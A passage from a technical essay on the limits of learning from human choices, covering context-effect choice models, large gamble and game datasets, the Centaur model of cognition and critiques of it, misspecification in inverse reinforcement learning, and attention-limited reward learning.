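$$u_j(S)=v_j+\sum_{k}v_j(\{k\})+\sum_{k<l}v_j(\{k,l\})+\cdots,$$

where $v_j$ is the item's own appeal, the next sum adds the effect of each other item on the menu, and the one after that adds the effect of each pair. Stopping after the single items leaves 379 parameters for 20 items. Seshadri and colleagues used this version to test independence of irrelevant alternatives on two surveys of travel in the San Francisco area, and rejected it in both. A test against the full universal logit was useless, because it kept rejecting independence even in simulations where independence was true.

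DeepHalo builds the same sum with a neural network that takes the items' features as input. Each layer averages information about all the items into a short summary, multiplies that summary by features of each item, and adds the result to that item's representation. In the basic design, one layer captures the effects of single items, a second adds the effects of pairs, and so on, so a developer can limit the complexity of the context effects by choosing the number of layers.

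A single context term solves the compromise task. Suppose items 1 and 2, the extremes, each score 5, and item 3 scores 0 but gains a bonus of 10 when both others are present. The right answers then have probabilities of 99.3%, 99.3% and 98.7%. Replacing the bonus with a 10-point penalty on each extreme whenever the other is present gives exactly the same probabilities on every menu. We therefore can't tell from choices whether the middle option becomes more appealing or the extremes make each other less appealing. This doesn't affect prediction, but it matters to anyone inferring values from choices.

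Zhang and colleagues tested DeepHalo on 81,086 trips from a London travel survey. The test loss was 0.864 for an ordinary logit, 0.683 for RUMnet, a neural random-utility model, and 0.643 for DeepHalo. On a large set of hotel searches, the loss was 2.624 for the logit, 2.576 for the best network without context effects, and 2.526 for DeepHalo. More flexible scoring therefore accounted for roughly four fifths of the improvement on the first dataset and half on the second, and context effects accounted for the rest. This split is rough because the networks also differ in other ways. Simple context effects may be enough in practice. On one of the San Francisco surveys, limiting DeepHalo to effects of single items and pairs raised its training loss only from 1.5331 to 1.5339.

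### Choosing in stages

Shoppers often draw up a shortlist before they decide. Xiao and Jia's consideration circuits imitate this by connecting several softmaxes. Each of the first units applies its own softmax to the menu, then passes on its choice probabilities and an average of the items' features weighted by those probabilities. A later unit applies another softmax to these averages, as if they were items, and uses the resulting weights to blend the incoming probabilities. The last unit's blend is the prediction.

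Five units can solve the compromise task. The table shows the limiting case in which every softmax simply picks its top-ranked option.

| Unit | Chooses from | Ranking | Menu 1, 3 | Menu 2, 3 | Menu 1, 2, 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | the menu | 1, 2, 3 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| B | the menu | 2, 1, 3 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| C | the menu | 3, 1, 2 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| D | results of B and C | 1, 3, 2 | 1 | 3 | 3 |
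| E | results of A and D | 2, 3, 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 |

Every unit has a fixed ranking, and the context effect comes entirely from the connections. On the full menu, D eliminates item 2, which E ranks first, so E is left with items 1 and 3.

Two stages are enough in principle, but they need much larger weights than three stages do. Xiao and Jia prove that for an error of $\varepsilon$, the largest weights must grow in proportion to $\frac1\varepsilon\log\frac1\varepsilon$ with two stages, but only in proportion to $\log\frac1\varepsilon$ with three. Adding more units to the first stage does not help.

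Because the circuits score features linearly, an option exactly halfway between two others can't have more than a one-third probability of being chosen among the three, at any depth, even though it is the purest compromise possible. Its weight is the geometric mean of the other two weights, which is never more than their average. The compromise theorem excludes this case by requiring that the three items not lie on a line. A network that transforms the features before the circuit scores them can remove the limit.

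On four standard datasets, circuits with fewer than 600 parameters had a lower average test loss than ten established choice models. They beat the best of these models by about 0.025 on two datasets but by less than 0.001 on the other two. The circuits also did well on hotel searches from a later period than the training data.

### Ten thousand pairs of gambles

In 2021, Peterson, Bourgin and colleagues measured how much each assumption in theories of risky choice reduces predictive accuracy, in *Using large-scale experiments and machine learning to discover theories of human decision-making*. They collected people's choices between two gambles in 9,831 problems, more than 30 times as many as in the largest earlier dataset. A gamble is a list of payoffs $x_i$ with probabilities $p_i$, and a theory must predict the share of people who choose gamble A over gamble B.

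They ordered the theories from most to least constrained and trained networks to learn the unknown functions in each. In expected utility theory, a gamble is worth $\sum_i u(x_i)\,p_i$, where $u(x_i)$ is how much people value the payoff $x_i$ and $p_i$ is its probability. A logistic curve converts the difference between two gambles' values into a choice probability. The learned $u$ flattened for larger payoffs and differed between gains and losses, much as economists had proposed. It outperformed all the classic formulas for $u$ and could be learned from a quarter of the data.

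Prospect theory, which Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky published in 1979, also transforms the probabilities, so a gamble is worth $\sum_i u(x_i)\,\pi(p_i)$. A fifth of the data was enough to learn a curve $\pi$ that predicted choices better than the published curves.

The next model still values each gamble separately, but the value can be any function of the gamble's payoffs and probabilities. This is a Bradley–Terry model with a neural network for the score. It improved on prospect theory by more than prospect theory had improved on expected utility. The least constrained model is a single network that takes both gambles as input and outputs the choice probability directly, as general preference models do for pairs of language model responses. Removing the requirement that each gamble have its own separate value produced the largest improvement.

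| Model | Problems where it predicted the majority choice |
|---|---|
| Expected utility, learned $u$ | 81.41% |
| Prospect theory, learned $u$ and $\pi$ | 82.33% |
| Unconstrained network | 84.81% |
| Mixture of theories | 84.15% |

The unconstrained network correctly predicts only about 34 more problems in 1,000 than the expected utility model. But the expected utility model already used a flexible network to learn its utility curve, so making that curve more flexible could not have closed the gap. Some of the remaining errors probably come from problems where people split almost evenly.

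Less constrained models also needed more data to predict well. With as little data as earlier studies had, theories designed by researchers tended to beat the networks. One of them, BEAST, combines expected value with several kinds of mental simulation. It predicted best on small samples, but the best network overtook it as the data grew. Cumulative prospect theory, the most popular modern version of prospect theory, likewise beat the original on small samples and did slightly worse on large ones. Unlike the original, it can't predict a preference for a dominated gamble, one that is worse in every respect. Peterson and colleagues suggest that a lack of data has kept psychological theories too simple.

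They then used the unconstrained network to guide their search for a better theory. Letting a payoff's utility depend on the other payoffs in the same gamble improved predictions only marginally, but letting it also depend on the competing gamble's payoffs improved them a lot. Their mixture of theories therefore has two utility curves and two probability curves, and networks that take both gambles as input determine how these are blended. One utility curve weighs losses more heavily than gains, and the other weighs them equally. One probability curve is a straight line, and the other exaggerates small probabilities. Dominated gambles get a fixed chance of being chosen.

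The mixture, which replaced the false constraint with a better one, nearly matched the unconstrained network's accuracy and needed less data. When adjusted to individual participants, it had a mean squared error of 0.058, against 0.063 for the best conventional version of prospect theory. So the optimists are right that removing a false constraint fixes the predictions, but no learned curve could make up for that constraint while it was in place.

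### Noise that varies from game to game

*Capturing the complexity of human strategic decision-making with machine learning* (Zhu, Peterson and colleagues, 2025) extended this approach to strategic games. Each of two players picks one of two options, and the payoffs depend on both picks. The dataset has 93,460 decisions in 2,416 games, which participants played once each without feedback.

Zhu and colleagues scored each theory by its completeness, the share of an unconstrained network's improvement over random guessing that the theory achieves. Nash equilibrium, in which each player responds perfectly to the other, reached 22%. A model with one step of reasoning about the opponent, some aversion to risk and noisy choices reached 82%. Its choice probabilities are a logistic function of the difference in expected utility times a constant $\eta$, which is the same in every game. A smaller $\eta$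 means more noise.

When networks set the main parameters separately for each game, completeness rose to 97%. It was still 96% when everyone reasoned exactly two steps ahead and the networks varied only the player's own noise and the noise the player expected from the opponent. The main false assumption therefore seems to be that noise is constant across games.

However, noise that varies between games is very flexible. If one option has the higher expected utility, a suitable positive $\eta$ can match any probability of choosing it between 50% and 100%, so the rest of the theory only needs to identify the more popular option. Kallus's warning about link functions that vary freely between comparisons applies here. So a completeness of 96% is weak evidence that people reason two steps ahead.

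Zhu and colleagues did find separate evidence for the noise. They built an index of game complexity from features that predicted the fitted $\eta$, such as how many steps of reasoning a game requires. In a preregistered experiment with 500 new games, the index correlated with response times (0.23) and with how unsure people felt about their choices (0.24). These correlations are modest, but they come from measurements the model had not used.

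### A language model trained on psychology experiments

Centaur goes furthest in removing constraints. *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition* (Binz, Akata and colleagues, 2025) describes how it was built. The team wrote out 160 psychology experiments as text, with about 10.7 million choices by 60,000 people, and fine-tuned Meta's language model Llama 3.1 70B to predict each choice from the instructions and everything the participant had seen and done so far. Centaur has no built-in theory of choice. It also reads the whole menu before scoring the options, so the floor from the compromise task does not apply.

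For participants outside the training data, Centaur's average loss was 0.44, compared with 0.56 for specialized cognitive models and 0.58 for Llama without fine-tuning. This means Centaur typically assigned a probability of about 64% to the choices people made, against 57% for the cognitive models. Its loss was the lowest in all but one of the experiments that Binz and colleagues compared. Centaur also predicted choices among three slot machines, although its training data contained no three-machine experiments. Its loss there was 0.42, against 0.98 for a cognitive model and 1.10 for guessing.

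This comparison is somewhat unfair to the cognitive models. *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind* (Namazova, Brondetta et al., 2025) points out that researchers normally fit such models to each participant, but here the models had to predict people they had never been fitted to. Centaur, by contrast, can adapt to a new person by reading that person's earlier choices.

Other critics suspect that Centaur relies too much on those earlier choices. Xie and Zhu (2025), in *Centaur May Have Learned a Shortcut that Explains Away Psychological Tasks*, found that it could beat cognitive models without a task description, but did worse than them on some tasks without the choice history. Liu and Ding (2025), in *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?*, replaced the instructions with one to always answer "J". Centaur didn't follow it and still beat the cognitive models on all four tasks tested. Given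 only the past choices, it beat them on two of the four. It did best with the original text, though, so it was using some of the other information.

Oh and Gobet (2026), in *Small Foundation Models of Human Cognition and Behaviour*, tested this more thoroughly on smaller models of the same kind. They kept the sentence structure and the past choices but hid what the stimuli and feedback were. This destroyed 75.7% of the information the models had learned and made their predictions worse than chance. In any case, past choices are a legitimate clue for prediction, since people repeat themselves. Relying on them is a problem mainly for the claim that Centaur models how people think.

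Predicting the next choice well also doesn't guarantee realistic behaviour over a whole experiment. Suppose someone picks the better of two slot machines 55 times, notices that the odds have reversed, and picks the other one 45 times. A model that repeats the last choice with probability 98/99 has an average loss of 0.056 after the first choice, compared with 0.69 for guessing. But when the model generates its own choices, it switches at random, regardless of the payouts.

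Namazova and colleagues found a milder version of this problem in Centaur. In a task where the better machine changed after 50 rounds, Centaur adapted only weakly, and in some runs it never switched. The comparison data for that task came from a simple simulated learner, not from people. But in another task, which varied how many choices remained, Centaur did not reproduce people's tendency to explore more when they have more choices left. Binz and colleagues had reported that Centaur earned about as much as people in the same task and explored to a similar degree, so whether it appears to match people depends partly on which statistics researchers compare. On a card-sorting test outside its training data, Centaur did worse than a specialized model at both predicting and generating choices.

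A model that gave the right probabilities for the next choice after every possible history would also generate realistic sequences, by the chain rule of probability. Centaur's failures to generate such sequences therefore mean that some of its next-choice predictions are wrong, probably after histories too rare in human data to affect the average loss much.

Pirolli (2025), in *Not Even Wrong*, objects that even good predictions would not make Centaur a theory of the mind, and calls the result "a unified model of behavior sans cognition". Oh and Gobet largely agree. They see such models as estimates of how predictable people are in a given experiment, which psychologists can use to judge how much a theory could improve.

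Oh and Gobet's results also show how much scale helps once the explicit constraints are gone. They trained fourteen models with 135 million to 14 billion parameters. For new participants in familiar experiments, a model with 0.6 billion parameters could match their reproduction of the 70-billion-parameter Centaur, provided that fine-tuning could adjust enough weights. The eight most comparable models, all fine-tuned with the same setup, had losses between 0.509 and 0.537 on this test. On 18 new experiments, their losses ranged from 0.788 to 1.033, and the larger models were clearly better. The plateau on familiar experiments may reflect randomness in people's choices or a limit of the training method, but they could not tell which. Either way, more participants in the same experiments would add little, while a wider range of experiments might help much more.

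## Inferring what people want from what they do

A network that predicts all of a person's choices can still be wrong about what the person wants. Inverse reinforcement learning, which Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell introduced in 2000, is a method for inferring an agent's goals from its behaviour. It depends on an assumption that can be wrong without raising the loss, as the health agency's assumed detection rate can.

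Suppose that someone picks option A over option B 73% of the time. Under Boltzmann rationality, the probability of picking A is $\sigma(\beta v)$, where $v$ is how much more the person values A and $\beta$ is a constant that measures how reliably they choose what they value. At least three explanations fit perfectly:

| Value gap $v$ | Constant $\beta$ | Interpretation |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | prefers A but often errs |
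| 0.5 | 2 | prefers A half as strongly and chooses more carefully |
| −1 | −1 | prefers B and tends to choose what they like less |

Observing choices that include a third option can reveal a wrong link function between values and choices, but not a wrong constant $\beta$, because a wrong $\beta$ only rescales the inferred values $v$. A larger network would estimate the product $\beta v$ more precisely, but it still couldn't separate $\beta$ from $v$.

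The first two explanations agree on which option is better, so the difference between them matters mainly when weighing one person's wishes against another's. But an assistant that accepted the third would keep giving the person the option they usually reject. Hardly anyone would believe the third explanation, but the choices provide no reason to reject it.

### Three models of rationality

Researchers usually describe the agent's situation as a Markov decision process. At each step the agent is in a state $s$, takes an action $a$, receives a reward and moves to a new state with probabilities that depend on $s$ and $a$. Each step of delay multiplies the value of a reward by the discount factor $\gamma$. A policy gives the probability of each action in each state. $Q^*(s,a)$ is the expected total discounted reward from taking action $a$ in state $s$ and acting perfectly from then on.

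Skalse and Abate (2023), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, list the three most common rationality models:

- An optimal agent only takes actions with the highest $Q^*$.
- A Boltzmann-rational agent takes each action with probability proportional to $e^{\beta Q^*(s,a)}$.
- A maximum causal entropy agent maximizes its expected reward plus a bonus, which is a weight $\alpha$ times the randomness (entropy) of its own choices.

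The last two models are equivalent for a single choice but can differ a lot over several steps. Suppose one door leads to a prize worth 1, and another leads to a room with ten prizes worth 0.5 each, from which the agent may take one. With $\alpha=\beta=1$ and no discounting, a Boltzmann-rational agent enters the room 38% of the time, because the prizes there are worse. A maximum causal entropy agent enters it 86% of the time, because picking at random among ten prizes earns a bonus of $\ln 10\approx2.3$. A researcher who saw someone enter the room 86% of the time would therefore conclude that its prizes were better than the single prize if they assumed the first model, but worse if they assumed the second.

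### Good predictions and wrong values

Machine learning is good at optimizing accuracy on observed signals, but Steinhardt and Evans argue that such accuracy does not ensure correct values for a model's unobserved variables. In one of their examples, someone walks to a café that has already closed. A model that assumes people know everything relevant will infer that this person wanted a walk.

In a more detailed example, Alice has nine days to complete a tedious task and leaves it until the last day. A fully rational agent would do the task on the first day or never. Steinhardt and Evans fitted a model that assumes optimal behaviour apart from random noise. After Alice had waited six days, the model assigned a very high probability to her not caring enough about the task to make the effort worthwhile. When she finished it on the ninth day, the model attributed all her behaviour to noise,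 and its estimate of how much she cared returned to roughly its starting value.

They also fitted a model that allowed for hyperbolic discounting, a tendency to give extra weight to the present. If an hour of tedious work tomorrow feels only half as bad as an hour today, then on every day except the last, Alice will prefer to wait until the next day to start, however much she cares about finishing. This model never assigned a high probability to her not caring.

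In this example the wrong assumption also makes predictions worse, so enough data could reveal it. The same is true of another of their examples, in which someone does boring work for 99 days to reach an important goal on day 100. A model in which the person enjoys boring work is right 99% of the time, and a model that includes the goal but gets some details wrong may score lower. A flexible network trained on complete records of many such people could learn to predict day 100 too. But Steinhardt and Evans point out that most available data consist of short snapshots of many different people, or of online activity only. Such records might show a student reading course notes but not taking the exam.

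Bob, a long-term smoker, is a harder case. He would go on smoking even if a universally effective treatment existed, perhaps because he is in denial about the health effects. The theory that he values smoking and the theory that he is addicted and doesn't value it both make accurate predictions across a wide range of situations. Steinhardt and Evans conclude that standard algorithms would not find his true values even with unlimited data from random hypothetical situations. An unconstrained network like the one Peterson and colleagues trained on gambles might predict Bob's behaviour well, but that would not settle whether an assistant should offer him cigarettes.

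### Splitting behaviour into a planner and a reward

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) formalized this difficulty as a theorem in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*. They describe a person by a reward function $R$ and a planner $p$, which represents all the person's rationality and biases and converts any reward function into a policy. A pair $(p,R)$ explains a policy $\pi$ if $p(R)=\pi$.

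The first theorem is that any reward function can explain any policy. The proof takes one line: let $p$ be the planner that ignores the reward function it is given and always returns $\pi$. The theorem assumes that the observer already knows the policy in every situation, so watching the person for longer can't help. If an assistant knows nothing else about the reward, then whatever it does, there is some reward function under which it falls short of the best achievable result by at least half of the largest possible shortfall.

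In other areas, a preference for simple explanations usually gets around impossibility results of this kind. Armstrong and Mindermann show that here it doesn't. They measure the complexity $K$ of an explanation by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it, and construct three absurd explanations that are about as simple as any:

- The person has no goals at all, and the planner always returns $\pi$.
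- The person gets a reward of 1 for whatever they actually do and 0 for anything else, and the planner picks the action with the highest immediate reward.
- The person gets −1 for whatever they actually do and 0 for anything else, and the planner picks the action with the lowest immediate reward.

Anyone who has a pair $(p,R)$ that explains $\pi$ can compute $\pi$ by applying $p$ to $R$, which takes only a short additional routine. Another short routine turns $\pi$ into any of the absurd pairs. So for every pair that explains $\pi$, including the true one,

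$$K(\text{absurd pair})\;\le\;K(\pi)+c_1\;\le\;K(p,R)+c_1+c_2,$$

where $c_1$ and $c_2$ are the lengths of the two routines. It is just as easy to reverse the sign of the true reward function and have the planner reverse it back. Simplicity therefore can't reliably distinguish a person's goals from their exact opposite. The explanation with a gap of −1 and a constant of −1 is a small example.

The proof assumes a reasonable programming language. Someone could design a language in which the true pair has a one-character program, but only if they already knew the true pair. In ordinary languages the extra routines are short, but they still matter a little. Under the usual simplicity prior, each extra bit halves an explanation's probability, so a difference of ten bits means odds of about a thousand to one. However, if "pick the smallest" is as short a command as "pick the largest", reversing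 the signs may add almost nothing to the program's length. Any strong preference for the true sign would then come from the choice of language.

Armstrong and Mindermann also conjecture that the true pair is considerably more complex than the absurd ones. They argue that describing a person's biases takes a lot of detail, and that judgments about what counts as rational vary between cultures and even with the order of questions. This conjecture seems less secure than the theorem. If behaviour really comes from a planner working on goals, the shortest program for $\pi$ may contain both, and then the true pair is about as short as the absurd ones. But the main conclusion holds without the conjecture, because even if the pairs are equally simple, simplicity can't identify the right one.

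The most important premise is that the observer sees only behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann give an example in which Alice is playing poker and calls with a hand that loses only if Bob has four tens. She may want the money and think, based on the cards, that four tens are unlikely. Or she may want to flatter Bob by letting him win, and infer from his confidence that he has them. Her action is the same in both cases, but the algorithm that produced it is different. Someone who could read the algorithm and knew what its variables stood for could tell what she wanted. Working out what the variables stand for in a human brain is itself a hard problem.

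### Which errors are harmless

These theorems allow any planner, however strange. Real people are more like Boltzmann-rational agents than like agents who seek out what they hate, so a slightly wrong rationality model might do little damage. Skalse and Abate (2023) work out exactly which mistakes are harmless for each of the three standard models. They assume unlimited data, so the algorithm finds a reward function that reproduces the behaviour perfectly under its assumed model. They then ask whether this reward function ranks all policies in the same order as the true one, or at least has the same optimal policies.

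| Assumed model | Errors that preserve the ranking of all policies | Errors that preserve the optimal policies |
|---|---|---|
| Optimal | none | none |
| Boltzmann | a wrong positive value of $\beta$ | any rule under which every action is possible and the best actions are the most likely |
| Maximum causal entropy | a wrong positive value of $\alpha$ | some, but with no simple description |

A wrong $\beta$ is harmless because doubling it has the same effect on behaviour as doubling every reward. Confusing the first two explanations of the 73% is therefore harmless too, but this argument doesn't extend to the third, because $\beta$ must be positive. In the right-hand column, the Boltzmann model is harmless even if people's errors follow a completely different curve, as long as they choose the best action more often than any other. Alice the procrastinator doesn't meet this condition, because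 on most days her most likely action is to wait.

The optimality model does worst. An optimal policy shows which actions are best but not by how much, so it can't determine the ranking of all policies even when the model is right.

None of the three models tolerates a wrong discount factor or wrong transition probabilities. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, explain why with an agent that can go to a destination directly or through a halfway point. Suppose the algorithm assumes $\gamma=0.95$. Take any reward function, add 950 to the reward for reaching the halfway point and subtract 1,000 from the reward for the next step. The total value of the detour changes by

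$$950-0.95\times1000=0,$$

so the algorithm can't tell the two reward functions apart. But if the person's true discount factor is 0.96, the change is $950-960=-10$, which may be enough to make the detour a bad idea. Larger additions and subtractions would make even a tiny error in $\gamma$ matter.

A wrong belief about the environment can reverse the inferred goal. Suppose a person walks on a slippery floor, where a step to the right is equally likely to land straight to the right, diagonally up to the right, or diagonally down to the right. One reward function gives 1 for each of these landings. Another gives −1 for landing straight to the right and 2 for each diagonal. Both average 1 for a step to the right, so if steps to the left have the opposite rewards, the two functions imply the same behaviour. On a dry floor, where every step goes straight, the first function rewards going right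 and the second rewards going left.

In their 2024 paper, Skalse and Abate measure the distance between two reward functions on a scale from 0 (they rank policies in the same order) to 1 (they rank them in the opposite order). Most pairs are close to 0.5. They prove that if the discount factor or the transition probabilities are wrong by any amount, none of the standard models can guarantee a distance below 0.5. They also show that no continuous rationality model can guarantee a good result when the observed policy differs slightly from what the model predicts. The simplest reason is that people who slightly prefer A behave almost the same as people who slightly prefer B.

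These are worst-case results, so a single pair of badly chosen reward functions is enough to rule out a guarantee. Few people value halfway points at 950 and the next step at −1,000. Skalse and Abate acknowledge that excluding implausible reward functions might avoid some of the problems. But a large network that can represent any reward function can represent implausible ones too, so making the reward more flexible worsens these ambiguities unless something else in training favours plausible rewards.

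### When small errors stay small

*On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (Hong, Bhatia and Dragan, 2022) reached a more hopeful conclusion. It represents the reward with parameters $\theta$ and measures the error in the rationality model by the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the person's true policy and the assumed one.

Their first theorem shows that when actions are continuous, for any assumed model and dataset, there is a true policy arbitrarily close to the assumed one for which the inferred reward is badly wrong. The squared error in $\theta$ exceeds half the largest possible squared distance between two parameter values, so it can be arbitrarily large if the parameters are unbounded.

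The proof changes the person's behaviour only at the exact actions in the dataset. In one example, actions are numbers between 0 and 1, and $\theta$ determines whether low or high numbers bring more reward. The person is Boltzmann-rational, except that if $\theta$ is below 0.001, any action within a tiny interval is a billion times more likely than the assumed model predicts. The interval can be so narrow that the policy as a whole hardly changes, but an observed action inside it is overwhelming evidence for a very low $\theta$, and the assumed model does not account for this evidence. As Hong and colleagues say, real biases are unlikely to be this adversarial.

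Their second theorem needs two assumptions. A single value of $\theta$ must fit the true behaviour best, and the logarithm of each action's probability must be strongly concave in $\theta$, with some constant $c>0$. Roughly, if someone already prefers chocolate to vanilla, making chocolate more rewarding must never make them switch to vanilla. Then

$$E\big[\|\tilde\theta-\theta^*\|^2\big]\le\frac{2}{c}\,E\big[D(\pi^*\|\tilde\pi)\big],$$

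where $\theta^*$ and $\pi^*$ are the true parameters and policy, and $\tilde\theta$ and $\tilde\pi$ are the inferred parameters and the assumed policy. Hong and colleagues call this a linear bound, but the left side is the squared error. To halve the bound on the error itself, a researcher has to cut the divergence to a quarter.

They also bound the divergence that a wrong discount factor causes, but that bound can be very loose. With four actions, rewards of at most 1 and discount factors of 0.95 and 0.96, the bound is 40 nats. A model that gave all four actions equal probability would have a divergence of at most $\ln 4\approx1.39$ nats.

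Their experimental results look much better than these bounds. In three small grid worlds, a simulated person could walk to a distant goal or stop at a nearer waypoint, with a 30% chance of moving in an unintended direction. The researchers assumed near-optimal behaviour, but the simulated person underestimated this risk or cared too little about the future. In a lunar landing game, the simulated pilot misjudged the power of the engines or had not finished learning. In all these cases, small errors in the assumed policy led to small errors in the inferred reward.

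The team then collected landings from ten people, who tended to misjudge gravity and crash before they had moved far enough sideways. They trained a network to imitate these people and gradually mixed its policy into the assumed one. The inferred reward became more accurate as the assumed policy came closer to the human one.

However, each of these experiments had only one unknown number to infer. In the grid worlds it was the value of the goal, and in the game it was the position of the landing pad. An algorithm that can adjust only one number can't move reward between a halfway point and the next step. This probably explains much of the apparent conflict with Skalse and Abate, who argue that the assumption of a unique best reward is false in most real cases. They also object to measuring error by the distance between parameters, since two tiny rewards with opposite signs are close together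 but imply opposite preferences. Hong and colleagues' results are most reassuring when a researcher already knows what kind of goal someone has and needs to infer only a detail.

### Letting a network learn the planner

If researchers don't know how people plan, a network might learn that as well. Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019) tried this early on in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*. They simulated people walking through 14-by-14 mazes in which some squares had positive or negative rewards. Some of these people planned perfectly, while others were short-sighted, gave in to temptation, or were over- or underconfident about the risk of slipping. Each type also had a version with Boltzmann noise.

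Shah and colleagues used a neural network as the planner. To get around Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem, they assumed that a person plans in the same way in all similar mazes. They also needed one of two further assumptions. One was that people are close to optimal, so they trained the network to imitate optimal agents and then adjusted the planner and the rewards together. The other was that the rewards are known for some tasks, so they trained the network on 7,000 mazes with known rewards before inferring the rewards in 1,000 others.

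These are the results for simulated people who planned perfectly. The last column shows how much true reward an agent earned by pursuing the inferred rewards.

| Method | Correct predictions of moves in altered mazes | Share of the maximum reward |
|---|---|---|
| Planner and rewards learned together from scratch | 72.4% | 2.6% |
| The same, after training on optimal agents | 63.6% | 88.5% |
| Planner learned from tasks with known rewards | 62.0% | 86.9% |
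| Exact planning algorithm, no network | 25.7% | 98.1% |

The method that predicted behaviour best learned almost nothing about what people wanted, while the least accurate one learned the most. High accuracy was hard to reach because many squares have several equally good moves. Learning from scratch earned the same 2.6% for all twelve types of person. The planner most likely accounted for nearly all of their behaviour and left the rewards meaningless, much as in the first of the absurd explanations.

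Shah and colleagues concluded that they gained much less from learning a person's biases than they lost by replacing an exact planner with an approximate network. Their detailed results favour learning more than this suggests. The exact planner did better for all six types without noise, but it assumed near-optimal behaviour and failed badly for some of the noisy types, earning only 8.7% when the person was Boltzmann-rational. Averaged over all twelve types, it earned 71.9%, compared with 89.5% for the planner learned from known rewards. The same kind of network earned 79.7% when combined with an assumption of Boltzmann rationality. A flexible planner can therefore help, but only with an assumption that connects it to the person's real goals.

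In 2021, Lawrence Chan, Andrew Critch and Anca Dragan tested many models of irrationality from psychology. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, report that a wrong rationality model could lead to large errors in the inferred reward in this study, and that the errors shrank as the model improved. Assuming Boltzmann choice for someone with a systematic bias can therefore lead to serious mistakes about what they want. Hong and colleagues mention a more surprising finding from the same work, that an irrational person can reveal more about their goals than an optimal one if the observer knows the type of irrationality. This makes sense because someone who always picks A over B reveals only which is better, while someone who picks A 73% of the time also reveals something about how much better it is.

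### Limited attention

Recent work applies the same problem to the comparisons that developers use to train language models. Xing (2026), in *Attention Limited Reward Learning*, starts from the observation that an annotator may choose evenly between two answers for two different reasons. The answers may be equally good, or one may have a serious flaw that is hard to notice. Xing writes the log-odds of choosing the first answer as

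$$\ell=\eta+\beta\Delta,$$

where $\Delta$ is the difference in value that the annotator would see after careful thought, $\beta$ is the attention they give to it, and $\eta$ is a default, such as a liking for confident prose. Both $\beta$ and $\eta$ can vary from one comparison to the next.

For any values and any levels of attention, some set of defaults reproduces the observed choices exactly. A 73% choice rate has log-odds of about 1, which could come from a value gap of 1 with full attention ($\beta=1$) and no default, or from a gap of −5 with a default of 6. Xing concludes that neither a larger reward model nor more comparisons of the same kind can by itself separate values, attention and defaults.

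Some biases in people's choices don't increase the loss of a Bradley–Terry model. If a confident tone always adds 2 to the log-odds that people choose an answer, the model scores every confident answer 2 points too high. It then fits the choices perfectly, even though it scores a confident answer 1 point above an unconfident one that is 1 point better.

Uneven attention can usually be detected in the comparison data. In one of Xing's examples, three answers have true values of 2, 1 and 0. Annotators pay little attention to the differences between the best answer and the other two, so they favour it over each with log-odds of only 0.4. But they easily see that the second is better than the third, and favour it with log-odds of 2. The best answer beats each of the others more often than not, but its average win rate is 60%, against 64% for the second answer, so a Bradley–Terry model ranks the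 second answer first. The model's predicted win rates are also wrong, because it assumes that log-odds add, which would give the best answer log-odds of 2.4 over the third instead of 0.4.

Xing looked for such inconsistencies in 15,001 votes between 32 language models on the public comparison site Chatbot Arena. The inconsistencies made up 4.2% of the variation in log-odds (measured as a weighted sum of squares), compared with about 2.5% expected from chance alone. That is enough to reject, at the 1% level, the hypothesis that a single score per model explains the votes. But ignoring the inconsistencies worsened predictions by only about 0.003 bits per comparison, and part of that was sampling noise. Pooling votes from different people and prompts could also cause the inconsistencies, so the result doesn't establish that attention was responsible.

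### Evidence beyond choices

The optimist's best reply is that goals can be inferred from more than choices. Xing analysed an experiment in which 25 people made 31,854 judgments about which of two bars was closer to a target angle. A single choice carried 0.33 bits of information about which bar was closer, but only 0.0001 bits about the size of the difference. The response time carried 0.035 bits about the size of the difference, since people took 2.2 seconds on average when the bars were equally close and 1.4 seconds when the difference was largest. Annotation platforms could easily record response times. But judging angles is much simpler than judging answers, and an annotator who misses a hidden flaw may decide quickly.

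People can also say what they want. Bob may say that he wishes he didn't smoke. Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem covers speech too, because talking is behaviour, and a strange enough planner could make someone say the opposite of what they want. Using Bob's statement therefore requires assuming that people usually mean what they say. This seems much safer than assuming that everything they do is noisily optimal, though it fails when people deceive themselves or others. Steinhardt and Evans discuss the related idea of relying on choices that people make after long reflection, expert advice or a trial period. They consider it promising but hard to turn into a safe and practical algorithm.

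Pretrained language models may offer the most help. Armstrong and Mindermann note that people routinely judge each other's preferences and irrationality, and often agree. They infer from this agreement that people share assumptions they didn't learn from behaviour alone. Human writing is full of such judgments, including many about smokers who want to quit, so a language model's training data contains them too. A model that represented most smokers as wanting to be addicted would predict that writing badly. Scale could then help, because a larger model can learn these shared assumptions in more detail. Such a model could also supply plausible goals for some tasks, much like the known rewards that made Shah and colleagues' method work.

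This changes the target from what Bob wants to what people would say he wants. The two often agree, but where they differ, minimising the loss on text trains the model to predict what people say. Someone also has to choose which people to listen to. Armstrong and Mindermann cite research in which American and Indian participants gave systematically different explanations of the same behaviour. A large enough model could learn to predict both kinds of explanation, but a developer could not work out from its accuracy which kind to use.

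## Independence between outputs, samples and errors

Many models assume that certain quantities are independent, meaning that once the context is known, one gives no further information about another. (The independence of irrelevant alternatives is a different assumption, about the odds between options on a menu.) A model may treat its outputs as independent of each other, and its training may treat the examples as independent. People who combine several models often assume that the models' errors are independent. All three assumptions are often false, and a larger network affects each of them differently.

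### Writing several words at once

Most language models write one token at a time, which is slow but, by the chain rule, requires no independence assumption. A masked diffusion language model instead starts with every position blank and fills in several blanks at each step. The network outputs a probability for every possible token at each blank, and the software then draws the tokens for that step separately, which treats them as independent given the text so far.

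*How Much Dependency Can a Marginal Rule See?* (Asadov, Kayumov and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which two blanks should read either "New York" or "Los Angeles", with equal probability. A perfect network gives "New" and "Los" 50% each in the first position, and "York" and "Angeles" 50% each in the second. Drawing the two words separately then produces "New Angeles" or "Los York" half the time. Each real city gets a probability of 1/4 instead of 1/2, so the loss is one bit (about 0.69 nats) above the minimum.

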